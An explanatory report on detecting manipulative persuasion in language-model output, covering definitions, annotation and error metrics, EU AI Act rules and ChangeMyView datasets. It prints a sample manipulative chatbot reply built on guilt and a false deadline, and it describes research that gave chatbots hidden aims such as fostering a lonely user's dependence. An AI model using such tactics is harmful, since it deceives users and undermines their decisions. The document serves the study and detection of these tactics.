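# Detecting manipulative persuasion in the output of language models

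## Rational persuasion, manipulation and the detection task

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write text that pushes the reader towards a belief or a choice, such as whether a rumour is true or which phone to buy. Manipulation detection is the task of separating text that influences people with evidence and argument from text that does so with fear, group pressure or falsehood. The distinction comes from philosophy and psychology. Building a program to apply it requires fixing the definitions, labelling example texts, and measuring how often the program misclassifies them.

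### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion is communication intended to change what someone believes, feels or does, without force. A woman who talks her neighbours into sharing a lawnmower has persuaded them, whatever she said to do it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this broad sense, for influence that a person can at least in theory resist. Some writers use it more narrowly. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), persuasion means giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation is something else. The broad sense is more useful for detection because it covers all the text that a detector has to sort.

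Rational persuasion works by giving reasons and evidence that the listener can examine and reject. For example, a mechanic might show a driver a worn brake pad and explain what will happen if it isn't replaced. Rational persuasion can still lead to a bad result. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who accepts sound advice to feed a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Rational persuasion can also appeal to feelings that bear on a decision, since those feelings are part of thinking it through.

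Manipulation works by bypassing or weakening the listener's reasoning, for example through biases, pressure or misrepresentation. A man who sulks until his colleague agrees to swap shifts is manipulating her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, peer pressure, nagging and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on the manipulator's). Several of these are plainly visible to the person being manipulated. Philosophers still dispute what, if anything, all ten have in common.

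Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief. It is broader than lying, which requires a false statement under the dictionary definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. A man selling a used car who parks it with the dented side against a wall deceives the buyer without saying anything untrue. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Not all manipulation is deceptive, since a colleague who sulks to get their way need not create a false belief.

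Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. The stock example is the robber who demands your money or your life. Kiener separates physical coercion, such as imprisonment, from coercion by threat. Only the second kind is possible through text. On one family of accounts, manipulation differs from coercion in degree, and sits on a scale of pressure somewhere between rational persuasion, which exerts none, and coercion, which leaves the victim no reasonable choice. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) also defines manipulation's place in relation to rational persuasion, deception and coercion.

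### The same advice, given two ways

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that an old laptop holds the only copy of the family photographs, and asks whether a backup drive is worth the money. A rationally persuasive reply might run:

Yes, I'd buy one. Drives can fail without warning, and if you have only one copy, you lose everything. A basic external drive costs about $60, and the copying takes an evening. You may not need one if your photos already sync to a cloud account.

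A manipulative reply could urge the same purchase:

> Imagine telling your children their baby pictures are gone because you wanted to save $60. Every parent I talk to sorted this out years ago. The price goes up tonight, so don't overthink it. Order the drive now.

Both replies recommend the same sensible purchase, and following either would keep the user's photographs safe, so a detector that looked only for bad advice would pass both. The rational reply gives a reason, a cost and a ground for refusing. The manipulative reply relies on guilt, the example of many other parents, a deadline and an instruction to stop thinking. El-Sayed and colleagues would call this process harm, which comes from the way someone is influenced, as opposed to outcome harm, which comes from what the person then believes or does.

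A message's style does not reliably show whether it is manipulative either. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on persuasion and computing, gives three sample messages against smoking. The first sets out the health risks, the second dwells on the pain that a smoker's illness would cause the family, and the third asserts that a single puff can cause instant, irreversible brain damage. The third message is false, but it reads like the first, as a plain statement of medical fact. Real text also mixes rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same conversation, and they concede that the distinction "is hard to sustain in practice".

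A general persuasion detector would flag the rational reply about the laptop along with the manipulative one, though it would be simpler to build. It might even flag honest advice more often. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far it moved people, so a persuasion detector would pick out well-informed answers. A detector specific to manipulation is urgently needed, because in the same experiments AI systems shifted views on UK policy 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. Participants could not tell manipulation from rational persuasion themselves, since the share of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to their sense that their partner had made things up.

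### What goes into a detector and what comes out

The smallest input for a detector is a single reply. *SafePersuasion* (Kong, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) used single online comments of 70 to 200 characters, without their threads, and lists the missing context among its limitations. Some manipulation is only visible over a whole conversation. Nagging, for example, is one request made many times, so no single message contains it. A chatbot can also adjust its tactics to each answer the user gives, or influence someone in steps too small to notice, which is why El-Sayed and colleagues regard long exchanges as a separate risk.

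A detector may also need facts about the user and the world. The line about the children's baby pictures would weigh more heavily on a parent who had told the chatbot about a recent bereavement. The sentence saying that the price of the drive goes up tonight is useful information if it is true, but if the chatbot made the deadline up, it is a falsehood designed to hurry the user. A detector that reads only the text can't tell these two cases apart because the wording is identical.

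A detector's simplest output is a yes or no. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes classification as assigning a category to an input, and here the categories are "manipulative" and "not manipulative". A detector can also name the persuasion technique, meaning a recognisable rhetorical move such as citing an authority or arousing guilt (some datasets call it a strategy). Kong and colleagues ask first whether a comment is rational persuasion or manipulation, then which of ten techniques it uses. Under their scheme, the manipulative laptop reply would use at least three techniques: negative emotional appeal, social conformity and scarcity.

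Many detectors produce a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which a reply counts as manipulative. A lower threshold catches more manipulation but raises more false alarms. Where to set it depends on how the detector is used. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest using detectors to block manipulative replies before the user sees them, or to provide a training signal that rewards a model for writing fewer of them.

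### Training and testing on labelled text

A labelled dataset is a collection of texts, each with a judgement, usually from a human annotator. Developers split it into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the detector until its outputs match the labels, and the development set to compare versions and choose thresholds. They save the test set for the end, because a detector can do well on texts it has already seen just because it has memorised them. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), for example, divides 3,939 arguments into 2,757 for training, 591 for development and 591 for testing.

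The labels in that dataset are readers' ratings of how far they agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. A program trained on them learns to predict agreement but learns nothing about manipulation, because nobody marked which arguments were manipulative. As late as May 2025, Kong could find no dataset that labelled both rational persuasion and manipulation (*Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, 2025).

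A developer can write the definitions into a prompt and ask a general-purpose language model to judge the text, instead of training a detector on labelled examples. This method, known as an LLM judge, requires no training set, or only a handful of examples in the prompt, but the developer still needs a labelled test set to measure how good the judge is. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that people can find ways around prompted safety classifiers, and they report better results from methods that adapt a model with between 100 and 10,000 labelled examples.

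### Counting the errors

If 100 of 1,000 chatbot replies are manipulative, the base rate, or share of manipulative replies, is 10%. A detector that flags 120 replies, 80 of them correctly, misses 20 manipulative replies and wrongly flags 40 that are not manipulative.

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly manipulative, here 80 out of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of manipulative texts that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. F1 combines them into one number, their harmonic mean:

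$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. Course notes from Dalhousie University give the general form, $F_\beta = (\beta^2+1)PR/(\beta^2P+R)$. A $\beta$ above 1 gives recall more weight, which suits an operator who considers a missed case worse than a false alarm. With $\beta = 2$, the detector above scores 0.77.

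Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure when manipulation is rare. A program that never flagged anything would judge 900 of the 1,000 replies correctly, so it would have 90% accuracy despite having zero recall.

Kong and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 their definitions and an instruction, but no examples. It reached a precision of 0.615 and a recall of 0.795, for an F1 of 0.693. Nearly four in ten of the comments it flagged had been labelled rational persuasion by the annotators.

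Precision also depends on the base rate of manipulation in the material being tested. If the imaginary detector is run on 10,000 replies of which only 100 are manipulative, a base rate of 1%, it still catches 80 of them. But at its earlier false-positive rate of 40 in 900, it also wrongly flags 440 of the 9,900 harmless replies, so precision drops from 0.67 to 0.15. In the SafePersuasion dataset, 722 of 1,887 comments are manipulative, a base rate of 38%. The rate is that high partly because language models were used to pick out likely manipulation before any comments were labelled. Precision measured on this dataset would not carry over to ordinary chatbot traffic if manipulation is rarer there.

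### Agreement between annotators

All these measures depend on the labels being correct. That is a large assumption for manipulation, so researchers have two or more people label the same texts independently and report inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which the labels match beyond chance.

Say two annotators each read 100 comments, and each labels 60 as rational and 40 as manipulative. They agree on 53 rational comments and 33 manipulative ones. Their raw agreement is 86%, which sounds high. But two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would both say "rational" with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ and both say "manipulative" with probability $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. They would agree 52% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement achieved above chance and divides it by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

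$$\kappa = \frac{0.86 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = \frac{0.34}{0.48} \approx 0.71$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the last two of their joint labelling rounds, Kong and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 85% to 89% of comments, with a kappa of 0.69 to 0.71. These two researchers had spent hours discussing their disagreements and still differed on more than one comment in ten. A detector tested against labels like these will be marked wrong on some comments where the annotators themselves would have disagreed.

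Kappa is hard to interpret when manipulation is rare. Suppose two annotators each flag 5 replies out of 100 as manipulative, with only one reply in common. They agree on 92% of the replies, but the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is 0.16. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.91 for the same labels. (Krippendorff's alpha, a third measure, allows for more than two annotators and missing labels.) When the measures differ this much, it is better to look at the counts. Here, the annotators agreed on one of the nine replies that at least one of them flagged.

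## Choosing a definition of manipulation that can be applied to text

Annotators need a rule for deciding which replies are manipulative. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly with two human beings in mind, and the rules often depend on what the speaker intended or what the listener noticed. An annotator reading a chatbot's reply may know neither. Five short messages show where the definitions disagree:

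- The rabies warning is true and frightening: "If a bat bites you, get to a clinic the same day. Once rabies symptoms start, almost everyone dies."
- The vaccine message is a correct appeal to expert consensus: "Medical bodies around the world have reviewed the evidence and agree that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism."
- The battery message is a calm argument that rests on an invented statistic: "A home battery would probably suit you. In a trial of 4,000 households, batteries cut electricity bills by 62%, so yours should pay for itself in about five years." Nobody ran the trial.
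- The fund message consists of true facts chosen one-sidedly: "This fund has beaten the market three years running, and you can take your money out whenever you like." The sender leaves out a high annual fee and the seven bad years before that.
- The petition message is a single sentence: "Everyone in your town has signed."

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. A shopping app that detected when a user was tired and sent offers then would fit this definition. Secrecy also distinguishes manipulation from coercion, because a victim of coercion, such as someone being robbed, knows what is happening.

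But some manipulation, like nagging, is done openly. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her trip to New York will make her parents sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels, even though she may know what he is doing.

Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that if the daughter can't resist the guilt, it is coercion. If she can resist but gives in, they say she has acted on a bad reason, but the decision is still hers. This reply saves the definition but excludes tactics that most people would call manipulation, such as nagging, so a detector that followed it would miss them.

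Klenk's second objection matters more for labelling text. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it actually stays hidden. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride therefore manipulates her only if she doesn't notice, so the same sales pitch could be manipulation for one customer but not the next. Annotators could instead label manipulative practices, meaning tactics that would probably manipulate an ordinary reader, whether or not they worked on a particular reader.

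On this account, the rabies warning and the vaccine message are not manipulation, because the reader can see what the sender wants and why. The battery message is manipulation for as long as the reader believes in the trial. The fund message is manipulation if the reader doesn't recognise it as a sales pitch. The petition message applies pressure openly, so it is manipulation only if the claim is false or the reader doesn't notice the pressure working.

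### Faulty mental states

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, as Shakespeare's Iago does to Othello. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. A manipulator can also misdirect someone's attention, so that they dwell on something that matters little to the choice.

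Noggle's account covers the visible guilt trip, since the daughter's guilt can be excessive whether or not she knows where it came from. Annotators can also use the account to tell which emotional appeals count as rational persuasion, because the emotion has to fit the facts, as it can with a graphic film about texting while driving.

Philosophers disagree about whose standard determines whether a mental state is faulty. Noggle holds that a manipulator tries to induce a state that the manipulator regards as faulty. Others, such as Jason Hanna, hold that the state must actually be faulty. The difference matters for language models, which can produce a false figure without any clear sense in which they believe or disbelieve it. An annotator using Noggle's version would have to determine what the model believed. A fact-checker could apply Hanna's version, but would risk treating honest mistakes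 as manipulation.

Pressure is the hard case for this account. A parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging may not believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate. Noggle replied in 2025 with what he calls the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as any influence that works by inducing a mistake. He argues that pressure fits this definition because it gets people to act against their own better judgement, which is a mistake just as a false belief is. The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether this will convince other philosophers. One reason for doubt is that the parent may have reasonably decided that ending the nagging was worth the price of a phone, in which case there was no mistake.

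The rabies warning passes because the fear matches the danger. The same true words would fail if they were sent every morning to an anxious person who never goes near bats. The vaccine message also passes, because it produces a true belief and well-placed trust. The battery message fails because it produces a false belief, and the fund message fails because it draws attention to three good years and away from the fee. The petition message also produces a false belief if some people in the town haven't signed. If they all have, whether it passes depends on whether the reader signs against their own judgement.

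### Careless influence

In Klenk's own proposal, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and picks a method of bringing that about without caring whether it shows the person any reasons they may have for going along. The definition requires neither secrecy nor a faulty mental state. Klenk's example is the reminders sent by the meditation app Headspace, which are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they show users a reason to meditate, but are manipulative if the designers would have sent them regardless, to keep people using the app.

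The obvious objection to Klenk's definition is that it is far too broad. Klenk accepts that it counts a great many commercial transactions as manipulative, since sellers rarely aim to show buyers what reasons they have. But Klenk replies that manipulation isn't necessarily wrong. Parents often get small children to do things without explaining why, and Klenk suspects that this is usually fine. The position is consistent, but a detector that used this definition would flag most advertising, and its operator would need a second test to find the cases worth acting on.

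Klenk also suggested in 2021 that machines might be able to influence people only by manipulating them, because most AI systems could not grasp causes, let alone reasons. If that were right, every persuasive reply from a chatbot would be labelled manipulative. Today's language models can set out and criticise reasons at length, so the premise is out of date. But a developer who rewards a model for keeping users talking, whatever its replies contain, is still being careless in Klenk's sense, even when a particular reply gives good reasons. An auditor might be able to establish this from the training records, but an annotator who has only the reply could not.

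Most of the verdicts on the five messages therefore depend on why the sender chose the words. The battery message is manipulative because someone who made up a trial didn't care whether it revealed a real reason. The petition message is also manipulative if the sender would have used the line for any petition. The rabies warning and the vaccine message may or may not be manipulative.

Klenk's condition concerns reasons for doing what the sender wants, and the three good years in the fund message may be a real reason to invest. Under this condition, a seller who chose those facts because they are reasons to buy would not be manipulating the reader, even though the message leaves out the fee.

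### A definition built on mechanisms

El-Sayed and colleagues wrote their definition for the output of generative AI. The output must be likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It must do so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information, and in ways likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making. The definition uses likely effects in place of the sender's intention, which makes it easier to apply when the sender is a program.

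They also list features of a model that can contribute to persuasion, group them into six mechanisms, and rank the mechanisms by their risk of process harm.

| Mechanism | Risk of process harm | Some of the features listed |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Higher | Fake expertise, posing as a human |
| Manipulative strategies | Higher | Fearmongering, social conformity pressure, gaslighting, threats |
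| Anthropomorphism | Intermediate | A human name, simulated emotion |
| Trust and rapport | Intermediate | Politeness, flattery, agreeing with the user |
| Alteration of choice environment | Intermediate | Anchoring on a first figure, cherry-picking |
| Personalisation | Lower | Remembering the user, adapting to the user's views |

One objection to the list is that harmless text uses many of the same features, including politeness and personalisation. El-Sayed and colleagues, for example, regard it as rational persuasion to give someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break from work. Framing is even harder to classify. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to it if they hear about a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not settled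 which psychological mechanisms make that kind of influence manipulative.

El-Sayed and colleagues present the list as a starting point and concede that the ranking "is not an exact science". The third part of their definition is a better reply, because a feature counts only where it is likely to damage someone's decision-making. But that likelihood depends partly on the reader. In one of their examples, an argument in technical language the audience can't follow is manipulation masked as rational persuasion, though the same argument might be good for an engineer.

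Even so, the five messages are easier to classify under this definition than under any of the others. The rabies warning arouses fear, but fearmongering means exaggerating or inventing a danger, so the warning doesn't count as manipulative. The vaccine message offers trustworthy evidence. The battery message misrepresents information, and the fund message cherry-picks it. The petition message is a clear example of social conformity pressure, which includes statements about what most other people do, and it would still be one if the whole town had signed.

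Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind took this approach in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, counting how often a model used each of eight manipulative cues.

### The definition in EU law

The European Union's AI Act contains a legal definition with much stricter conditions. Article 5(1)(a) bans the sale or use of AI systems that rely on "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must aim at, or result in, "materially distorting the behaviour" of individuals or groups by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". This must lead people to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, someone "significant harm".

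The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published guidelines on it two days later, but they are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* state that all the conditions must be met at once, with a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm. They also call for a narrow reading of the ban because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

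Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban can apply even if no human intended any manipulation, since a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data. It also covers cases where people know that someone is trying to influence them but can't resist. Here the Commission agrees with Klenk, against the hidden-influence view, that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden.

Under the guidelines, a system breaks the rule only if the distortion goes beyond "lawful persuasion", as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports from paragraph 78. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission's test is whether persuasion stays within the bounds of transparency and respect for individual autonomy. Lawyers can work with those criteria, but they are less useful to annotators, because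 a reply can look open and respectful while the company behind it conceals a commission on every sale.

The rabies warning and the vaccine message are presumably lawful. The battery message uses a deceptive technique, but the ban would apply only if a poor purchase amounted to significant harm. The ban could cover the fund message if it misled someone into losing their savings, but it almost certainly could not cover the petition message. It also would not cover a chatbot that used guilt and a false deadline to sell someone a backup drive they needed.

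Akbulut and colleagues regard a definition based only on outcomes as too narrow for testing a model before release. At that stage, a developer can reliably observe only the model's behaviour, and researchers cannot ethically cause real harm to volunteers in order to measure it. A detector can look for the techniques that Article 5 describes, but the harm has to be established in other ways.

### Fast and slow thinking

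Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking, which people are mostly unaware of, from slow, deliberate reasoning. Annotators might be tempted to use this distinction as a shortcut and assume that manipulation works on fast thinking and rational persuasion on slow. The assumption has some basis, since many hidden influences, such as framing effects, do seem to rely on automatic processes, and El-Sayed and colleagues mention heuristics in their definition.

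Testing for manipulation by asking whether a message relies on a mental shortcut fails on two of the five messages. The vaccine message does rely on one, since the reader trusts the experts instead of going through the studies, but that is sensible. El-Sayed and colleagues themselves cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that simple rules drawn from experience can beat lengthy analysis when a situation is uncertain. The battery message invites the reader to do some arithmetic, and a reader who carefully checks the payback period against last year's bills will still be wrong. An annotator who used this test would flag the vaccine message, which is honest, and pass the battery message, which is not.

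Klenk discusses a wartime example that depended on everyone involved thinking carefully about what other people might believe. Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected, knowing that those soldiers would see through the offer. The propagandists hoped white soldiers would be unsure whether the black soldiers had seen through it, or would suspect other white soldiers of doubting their black comrades. The resulting distrust was enough to get the African American units pulled back, without anyone having to believe the promise.

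Readers also differ in how quickly they think about a text. A parent whose child has just been bitten will react to the rabies warning at once, while a vet might read the same words slowly and check the dose schedule. An annotator can't tell from the text which of them will read it.

### Manipulation for a good cause

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation separates the question of how to identify manipulation from the question of whether it is wrong. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's emotions to find a hidden bomb is manipulating the terrorist, and most people would think it justified. Without this separation, annotators may hesitate to call text manipulative when they approve of the result, for example when a chatbot frightens a smoker into quitting with invented symptoms.

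*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into PUPPET, a taxonomy of manipulation in conversations between people and language models. The first part of the taxonomy is for identifying manipulation and has three dimensions. Hiddenness is the gap between the model's apparent goal and what it is really optimising for, such as a sale. Exploitation of vulnerabilities covers the use of emotions, social norms, and limits on attention. Targeting is how closely the model tailors its influence to one person. An action can count as manipulation without having all of these features.

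The second part concerns morality. The annotator considers whether the influence benefits the user or serves a competing interest. Its seriousness depends on how vulnerable the user is, whether the user can undo the action, and how much power each side has. Shen and colleagues note that what is good for the individual can differ from what is good for society. A model that nudges someone away from a considered personal choice might help the population and still be paternalistic towards that person.

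For one dataset, researchers gave a chatbot hidden aims in pairs, one harmful and one prosocial. With a lonely user, for example, the harmful aim might be to make the user more dependent on the chatbot, and the prosocial aim might be to offer support without reducing the user's independence. A detector that recognised only harmful aims would miss covert steering towards good ones.

Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably, because they hold that undermining someone's reasoning always does some harm. This makes little practical difference to labelling, since they also record the process separately from its results. Another advantage of keeping the moral question separate is that annotators who disagree about vaccination could still agree that a message threatens the reader with the contempt of their friends.

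### What an annotator can and cannot see

The definitions differ most in how much they require beyond the text itself. The table uses Noggle's original version of the faulty-mental-state account.

| Definition | Technique | Sender's intent | Truth | Reader's weaknesses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | Yes | Only for deception | Yes | Yes, the influence must stay hidden |
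| Faulty mental state | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, an attempt is enough |
| Careless influence | No, any method will do | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mechanism-based | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No, a likely effect is enough |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Yes | Not necessarily | For deceptive techniques | No | Yes, a changed decision and actual or likely harm |

Only the technique can be reliably identified from the text alone. A fact-checker can often establish whether a claim is true, but finding out what the sender left unsaid takes more work. With a chatbot, the operator's hidden instructions to the model may contain evidence of intent, and a developer who runs a detector can read them. Earlier messages in the conversation might reveal the reader's weaknesses. The effect on the reader can be known only if someone measures it.

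El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is the most practical starting point for a detector because annotators can apply it without judging what a model intends or waiting for harm to occur. Its third part, on damage to decision-making, is the weakest because annotators have to imagine a typical reader.

Annotators will sometimes disagree about what counts as manipulation, and better instructions may not fix this. Cohen argues that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions and no sharp boundary, only cases that resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, naming the feature that prompted the complaint matters more than agreeing on a definition. For the petition message, an annotator can record social conformity pressure and mark the claim about the town as unchecked.

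## What ChangeMyView and other opinion-change datasets record

Much of the persuasive writing that researchers have collected comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people say when someone has changed their mind. The labels in this data show which texts changed someone's mind, but not whether they did so through rational persuasion or manipulation. Later researchers added labels for how people on the forum argue, but these don't separate the two either.

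### The forum and its delta

On r/ChangeMyView, a user posts an opinion and the reasons for it, and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster responds with a delta (Δ) and explains what changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard. Opening posts must be at least 500 characters long, posters must engage with their challengers promptly, and moderators enforce the rules.

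Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) noted in *Winning Arguments* that ChangeMyView provides a rare kind of data, in which several people try to change the same person's mind about the same opinion and that person reports which attempt worked by awarding a delta. Their dataset covers discussions from January 2013, when the forum opened, to August 2015. The training set has 18,363 discussion trees, each consisting of an opening post and all its replies, with about 1.1 million posts and replies in total. The test set has 2,263 trees from the last four months. Other readers can also award deltas, but the researchers counted only those from the original poster.

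Most attempts to change a poster's view fail. In discussions with at least ten replies from challengers, about 70% of posters awarded no delta. In busy discussions, the first two challengers were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth, and a challenger who had gone more than five rounds with the poster had almost no chance. A good argument may therefore have received no delta because it arrived late.

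### Predicting which reply wins

Tan and colleagues wanted to know whether wording affects success, so they compared replies that made similar points. For each challenger who won a delta, they looked in the same tree for an unsuccessful challenger whose opening reply used the most similar vocabulary. They measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together:

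$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one reply has 40 distinct words, the other has 50, and they share 15, there are 75 distinct words in total and the similarity is 15/75, or 0.2. The researchers ignored common words such as "the", and dropped opening replies of fewer than 50 words because some were only questions. They also required at least ten challengers and three failed attempts before the poster's last reply, so that the poster had probably seen enough arguments to choose between. This left 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for testing. The task was to pick the winner of each pair, so random guessing is right half the time.

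"Winning Arguments" (Tan et al., 2016) tested two main groups of features in ChangeMyView replies. One measured how many words a reply shared with the opening post. The other described the reply's style, including its length, pronouns, hedges, links and formatting, and how intense or pleasant its words were. Replies that changed the poster's view tended to be longer and calmer, to contain more links, and to use different content words from the opening post.

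A model given only the length of the opening replies was right about 60% of the time, and one given their individual words was right 59.6% of the time. A model using features for overlap with the opening post reached 65.1%. It did almost as well when the researchers cut both replies to the same length, which left the length-only model no better than chance. When the models were given everything a challenger wrote in the exchange, the length-only model scored 66%, and the overlap model scored about five points higher.

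None of these features measures whether a reply is honest. A link to a sound study counts the same as a link to a page that contradicts the reply. Tan and colleagues studied how people phrase their arguments, and they state that they did not try to identify reasoning strategies.

### A misleading reply can earn a delta

In one discussion from the dataset, a poster argues that people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they aren't reckless. One challenger replies that without speed limits nobody could say what counts as reckless, and that courts and insurers would struggle to decide who caused an accident. Another replies that mixing fast and slow cars is dangerous, because a driver doing 65 catches up with one doing 40 before there is time to react. The second challenger won the delta. This challenger cites no statistics but gives a reason the poster can check against their own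 driving experience.

Suppose a third challenger had written:

> My county scrapped speed limits on its rural roads in 2011. Deaths tripled within a year, and my brother was one of them.

Suppose also that the county never scrapped its limits and the challenger has no brother. If the poster believed the story and awarded a delta, the dataset would record a success, as it did for the honest reply. If the honest reply had won no delta, the procedure could have paired the two replies, with the invented story as the winner and the honest argument as the loser. A program trained on such pairs would learn to favor replies that persuade, whether or not they are honest.

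Treating a delta as a warning sign would be no better, since good arguments win deltas too.

### Logic, emotion and credibility

In *Analyzing the Semantic Types of Claims and Premises* (2017), Hidey, Musi and colleagues labelled the kinds of appeal that forum users make. They took 78 discussions between a poster and a single challenger from the data Tan and colleagues collected. Half had ended in a delta. Eight students marked the claims and the premises (the reasons given for a claim). Crowd workers then assigned each premise one or more of Aristotle's three modes of persuasion: logos (an appeal to reason), pathos (to emotion) and ethos (to someone's credibility).

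Logos appeared in 44% of sentences, pathos in 29% and ethos in 3%. The workers' majority labels agreed well with an expert annotator's (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73). Premises that combined logos with pathos were more common in discussions that ended in a delta (23%) than in those that did not (17%).

The labels logos and pathos do not separate rational persuasion from manipulation, as the examples that Hidey and colleagues gave their annotators show. One example of logos is the argument that healthy eating prolongs life because the oldest man in the US ate a strictly fat-free diet, but one man's diet is very poor evidence. An example of pathos is the warning that doctors should prescribe fewer antibiotics because their spread will threaten the next generation. This may frighten readers, but the danger bears directly on the decision. In an example of ethos, a person says that fracking is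 terrible and that they have lived next to a pipeline since childhood. An annotator can label this appeal correctly without knowing whether the claim about the pipeline is true.

### Personal attacks

In *Before Name-calling* (2018), Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues studied ad hominem arguments, which attack the opponent instead of the opponent's case. ChangeMyView has a rule against rude or hostile comments. Its moderators delete comments that break the rule, and Reddit helped the researchers recover the deleted text. The moderators had marked 3,866 of about 2 million posts (0.2%) as breaking the rule.

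The labels are fairly reliable. Two groups of six crowd workers judged 100 comments without seeing the rest of the discussion, and the groups agreed with a kappa of 0.79. On a larger sample, the workers' labels matched the moderators' 87.8% of the time. A neural network trained on 7,242 comments, half of them attacks, was right 81% of the time.

If 0.2% of comments on the forum as a whole were attacks, and the network caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 19% of other comments, fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be correct. The true share might be higher, because the researchers deliberately chose harmless comments that resembled the attacks.

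A personal attack is not necessarily manipulation. Habernal and colleagues asked workers to mark the words that made a comment an attack. Vulgar insults made up 31% of the causes they found, and jibes about the opponent's ability to read made up 13%. Someone who calls a stranger an idiot is probably not trying to change the stranger's mind, and in nearly half of the threads with a single attack, the attack was the last comment. Some remarks about a person are also relevant to the argument, such as pointing out that a user who recommends an investment fund sells it. A courteous comment with an invented statistic, however, would not break the rule against hostility.

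### Six strategies, one called manipulative wording

*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* comes closest to the missing label, at least in its terms. Its method scores each forum reply on six strategies:

- Attack on reputation targets a person or group instead of the topic.
- Justification supports a statement with an explanation or appeal.
- Simplification makes a problem look simpler than it is.
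- Distraction draws attention away from the main point.
- Call urges the reader to act or think in a certain way.
- Manipulative wording uses loaded, exaggerated or confusing language to affect the reader emotionally.

For each strategy, a language model first writes an analysis of the reply and then scores it from 1 to 10. The researchers tried two ways of using the six scores to predict which reply in a pair had won the delta. Averaging them gave accuracies of 60.6% to 62.8%, depending on the language model. Feeding them into a small neural network trained on past winners gave 61.3% to 64.5%. When the same language models read the opening post and directly rated how persuasive each reply was, accuracy was 59.0% to 62.0%. The best result, 64.5%, is slightly lower than the 65.1% that Tan and colleagues got in 2016 by counting shared words.

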